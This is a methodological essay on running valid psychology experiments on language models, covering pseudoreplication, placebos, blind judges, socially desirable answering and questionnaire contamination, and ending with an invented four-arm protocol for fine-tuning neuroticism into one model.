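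Comparing a treated arm with a control arm only works if both use the same model. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a study that found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. A researcher who tested the control arm in March and the treated arm in June would have compared two different models. Alternating between the arms during testing avoids most of this problem, and running both on the same downloaded weights avoids all of it.

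Changing one detail in a prompt can also be a fat-handed intervention, one that changes more than the researcher intended. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gui and Toubia asked a model about purchases of a product at different prices. When the price was $8 instead of $5, the model answered as if competitors' prices had changed too, and the predicted chance of a purchase at first rose with the price. Gui and Toubia got plausible answers by telling the model about the experiment, which would invite demand characteristics in a study of people.

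### How many runs make a sample?

Lin gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as if they came from 1,000 participants. This is pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey research for the cost of such repetition, called the design effect:

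DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers in each cluster, such as all the answers to one question, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the total number of answers by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, had each of eleven models rate 192 descriptions of people 400 times each, giving 76,800 answers per model. If half the variance lay between descriptions, the design effect would be 1 + 0.5 × 399, or 200.5, and those answers would be equivalent to about 383 independent ones. They allowed for this by grouping the answers by description when calculating standard errors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting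 every answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

What counts as a unit depends on the claim. For a claim about how one model responds to frightening text, the units are different frightening texts and questions. For a claim about what fine-tuning does to that model, the units are separate training runs, because two runs on the same examples can turn out differently. For a claim about language models in general, the units are different models, so a thousand runs of one model count as one unit.

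Few studies include enough models to support claims about language models in general. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptive. According to *GYROval*, significance tests on 11 to 20 models give false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the models also aren't independent. Developers train them on much of the same text, so twenty models may provide considerably less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

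Effect sizes can also mislead, because repeated runs of one model differ much less than people do. Dividing by the standard deviation of those runs can turn a trivial shift into a very large Cohen's d. Researchers can instead divide by the standard deviation among people or report the change in scale points.

### Placebos and blind judges

Extra text or training of any kind can change a model's answers, so researchers still need a comparison that includes everything except the supposed active ingredient, even though a model, unlike a patient, has no hopes for its treatment. In Shin and colleagues' study, distressed conversations raised approval 19.3 points above the level after a single factual message. Neutral conversations accounted for 6.4 of those points, although that part was not statistically significant.

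The placebo for steering is an equally strong push in another direction. Martorell and Bianchi used random directions, which may be too easy a comparison because a model's activations have thousands of dimensions and a random direction probably corresponds to nothing in particular. Steering toward another trait, such as orderliness, would be a stricter test. The placebo for fine-tuning is equally long training on another trait, much as PEACH used participants with other goals as a comparison group.

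Judges of a language model's replies can be blinded more fully than the friends who rated PEACH's participants, because nobody has to tell the judges that an experiment took place. Shin and colleagues' model judge received only the text of each reply. But a reply to a desperate user will often mention the despair, so a judge may be able to guess the condition.

Judges also differ in how leniently they score. Two of the study's researchers rescored 72 replies without knowing the model or the condition. Their average ranking agreed fairly well with the model judge's (a correlation of .70), but their scores were about 24 points higher, nearly twice the 12.9-point effect of distress. Equal leniency toward all replies doesn't affect comparisons between conditions, but leniency toward warm replies alone would create a difference. The researchers can't tell from the human scores which kind occurred,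 because they chose the 72 replies to check the ranking, not to estimate the effect of distress again.

### After the prompt is gone

A prompt's effect ends with the conversation, so a follow-up three months later makes little sense. But researchers can delete the prompt and test what remains in the same conversation. Martorell and Bianchi told models to reply as happily or as sadly as possible, or at opposite extremes of three other states, then deleted the instruction and applied their probes to the reply alone. The probe scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly in 31. Because a model reads its earlier replies as input, its own emotional wording could keep an induced state going after the instruction is deleted.

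An inventory can look more coherent than it is when a model answers all the items in one conversation. Lin points out that each answer becomes part of the text the model continues. A model that happens to agree with "Worries a lot" may then agree with later items about tension because of that earlier answer. Asking each item in a separate conversation prevents this.

Researchers can do a real follow-up after fine-tuning a model, but the test conversations should differ from the training examples in topic and format, because the model may have learned to be anxious only in situations like those examples.

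### Models that know the questionnaire

Demand characteristics are a bigger problem with language models than with people, because developers train the models to follow instructions, and the training text probably included common personality inventories and articles about them.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models from four companies a 100-item Big Five inventory and varied how many items they asked at once. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 with one item per conversation to 2.02 with 20, while its scores on the other four traits, where a high score is flattering, rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, larger than the change in neuroticism after eight weeks of paroxetine. A researcher who asked 20 items at once before an intervention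 and one at a time afterwards would seem to have made the model much more neurotic.

A language model given several questionnaire items together can probably tell that they measure personality. From five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one changed its scores about as much as asking five items at once. Paraphrasing the items didn't reduce the bias toward socially desirable answers, and rewriting them all as reverse-scored items only halved it. These models are old now, but among those tested, the bias was larger in the newer and bigger ones.

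Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested what 21 models, including GPT-5, knew about four inventories. The models almost always named the trait that an item measures, but they could have done this without memorizing the items, because anyone who understands "is talkative" can connect it with extraversion. When the researchers removed the key word from an item, the models supplied it 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 79 percent of the time. When asked for an item by its number, the models gave answers that were, on average, no closer to the real wording than a plain definition of the trait.

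Most models seem able to identify what questionnaire items measure without having memorized them word for word, and that is enough to produce a chosen result. When researchers asked GPT-5 to aim for a particular score on a five-point scale, it missed by 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by 1.73. Rewording the items, as in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025), protects against memorized answers but not against a model that can interpret the new wording equally well.

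Forced choice helps more. Respondents say which of two statements describes them better, so if both are equally flattering, neither makes a better impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 such pairs and compared them with ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements. Nine models played 50 invented personas, who answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, trying to impress significantly shifted all five traits in all nine models. With the matched pairs, it significantly shifted only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait.

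The pairs recovered the personas' intended traits less well than the ratings did, perhaps partly because they yielded only half as many answers. They may also miss real change if an intervention makes a model calmer, kinder and more organized at once, because both statements in a pair might then fit it better and the choice between them would hardly change. Okada and colleagues studied faking on command, so the pairs may work less well against flattering answers that nobody asked for.

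Sociologists also get past polite answers by asking people to judge short descriptions of strangers. Several details vary at once, which makes it harder to see what the study is about. Weeber and colleagues tested about 500 people per experiment and their eleven models this way. In one experiment, respondents played a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The six models trained to follow instructions rated trans women the same as those men or up to 0.15 points higher.

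On a question-answering test, however, the same models mostly favoured stereotypical answers. Weeber and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reduce socially desirable answers in models as it does in people, because words such as "trans" trigger polite reactions learned in later training. The gap between the two tests supports this, but the evidence about training is mixed. Of the five instruction-trained models that have a version without that training, only three rated trans women higher than that version did. The question-answering test doesn't measure a model's true attitude either, since it is a different task.

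Researchers can check how much a model can guess about an experiment. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) describes quizzing a model about published experiments before using it to replicate them. For a trait study, researchers could show the materials to a separate copy of the model and ask for the hypothesis. Bargh's team similarly questioned students after the word task about old age. A correct guess does not prove that the model adjusted its answers, but those answers alone would no longer be good evidence of a changed trait.

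### Who stands in for the persons?

PEACH's participants volunteered to change, which a model can't do. A researcher can write in a prompt that the model wants to be calmer, but this only adds another instruction.

Fine-tuning a model on its own anxious replies is loosely like practising a behaviour for weeks, since in both cases repeated behaviour leads to a lasting change. But training adjusts the model's weights directly, whereas in people much of the change may come from how others respond to the new behaviour.

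The lack of a population is a bigger obstacle. Factor analysis needs answers from many different people. According to Lin, factor models from human data fit the answers of language models poorly, and models may agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". The poor fit could mean that models have no such traits, or that researchers treated the wrong thing as a person. There are three candidates:

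- **Repeated runs:** If a researcher asks each item in its own conversation, the runs share nothing that could make the answers to different items correlate. If the researcher asks all the items in one conversation, they may correlate only because the model stays consistent with its earlier answers. Either way, the correlations don't describe differences between individuals.
- **Personas:** Okada and colleagues gave their 50 personas traits that correlate as they do in people. This suited their purpose, but a factor analysis of the answers would mostly return the structure that the researchers had put in, as with students who answer for fictional characters. Simulated people also lack independent errors. Averaging many people's guesses works because their mistakes cancel out, and Lin cites a study in which simulated participants failed to reproduce this effect.
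- **Different models:** These are the best candidates, because they do differ consistently. Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, analysed models' ratings of words and separated each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from its particular reactions to individual words. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance, and each model's pattern carried over from one kind of rating to another. But a factor analysis of a 60-item inventory needs hundreds of respondents, and there are not hundreds of unrelated models.

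Researchers therefore cannot apply invariance tests like those used on the PEACH data to a single model, at least in their usual form. They can instead change one part of a trait and see whether the other parts change too.

### A protocol for raising neuroticism in one model

Suppose researchers want to make one downloadable model more neurotic and find out what they have changed. They train it only on worry, which belongs to the anxiety facet, and leave out sadness and irritability. All the numbers below are invented. The experiment has four arms:

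- **Untouched:** the original model.
- **Worry training:** the model after fine-tuning on 2,000 replies that fret about what could go wrong. Each training conversation opens with a user describing a stressful week.
- **Sham training:** the model after fine-tuning on 2,000 unusually imaginative replies to the same opening messages.
- **Acting:** the original model with an instruction to answer as a very anxious person.

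The researchers repeat each kind of training ten times with different random seeds, because the training run is the unit of analysis. They measure all five traits with a reworded 60-item inventory and ask each item in its own conversation.

The researchers also give every arm 200 tasks that never mention feelings, such as checking a travel plan, or answering a factual question and then being asked "Are you sure?". Judges who don't know which arm a reply came from count the replies that add needless warnings or withdraw a correct answer. The researchers write down beforehand what a neurotic model should do, because intuition is unreliable. For example, Lin reports that in simulations of Milgram's obedience experiment, models prompted to be highly agreeable refused to continue much earlier than models without a personality prompt.

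Finally, they run every test twice, once after an opening message about a stressful week and once without it. In the acting arm, the second test also leaves out the instruction.

With the opening message, the neuroticism scores are 2.1 for the untouched model, 2.1 after sham training, 2.8 after worry training and 4.5 for acting. Worry training raised the score by 0.7 points, which is one standard deviation in people. Sham training left the score unchanged, so training in general does not explain the rise. The rest of the data would depend on what worry training changed, and the table gives the difference between worry and sham training under each explanation.

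| Measure (invented numbers) | Common cause | State artifact | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety items, with the opening message | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Depression and volatility items, with the message | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| All neuroticism items, without the message | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Worried replies in tasks, with the message (percentage points) | +20 | +20 | +1 |
| Worried replies in tasks, without the message (percentage points) | +18 | +1 | +1 |

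If the scores of the ten runs in each trained arm have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of a difference between the arms is 0.2 × √(2/10), or about 0.09, which is small enough to easily distinguish 0.7 from 0.1.

In the common-cause pattern, training on worry also raises sadness and irritability, which were not trained, and the change appears in behaviour and in conversations unlike those used in training. A densely connected network could also produce this pattern. Even if there is a common cause, it might be the model's picture of an anxious person, which training has made it more likely to portray. That would still be a trait in the sense of a lasting tendency, but it might not resemble a human trait in any other way.

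In the state-artifact pattern, the trained behavior depends on the opening message. The model has learned to fret when a user has had a bad week, and a researcher who always tested with that message would mistake a passing state for a lasting change. In the compliance pattern, only the model's answers to the personality inventory change. It gives answers that fit its training when a question is recognizably about personality, but handles the travel plan as before.

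The compliance pattern is informative only if the tasks can detect neuroticism. The acting arm tests this by explicitly instructing a model to be very anxious. If that model gives worried replies no more often than the unmodified model, the tasks are too insensitive, and the researchers need better ones. If it gives them 35 percentage points more often, a difference of +1 percentage point after worry training is informative.

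Scores on the other four traits can help show whether worry training raised neuroticism or just made the model's answers less self-flattering. Salecha and colleagues found that self-flattering answers keep neuroticism scores low and the other four high. If training raised neuroticism by 0.7 points and lowered agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness by about as much, it might simply have reduced this self-flattery. Sham training controls for this only if it reduces self-flattery as much. Repeating the inventory with matched pairs would help, since a general drop in self-flattery should hardly affect the choice between two equally flattering statements.

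Real results would probably be mixed, such as a rise of 0.7 on the inventory with the message, 0.4 without it, and 6 percentage points more worried replies. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how large each difference must be to count. New runs are so easy that they could otherwise keep changing the prompts until one of the patterns appeared. Even a clear result would apply to only one model. To claim that worry training makes language models neurotic, they would have to repeat the experiment on perhaps twenty models from different developers and treat each model as a single data point.
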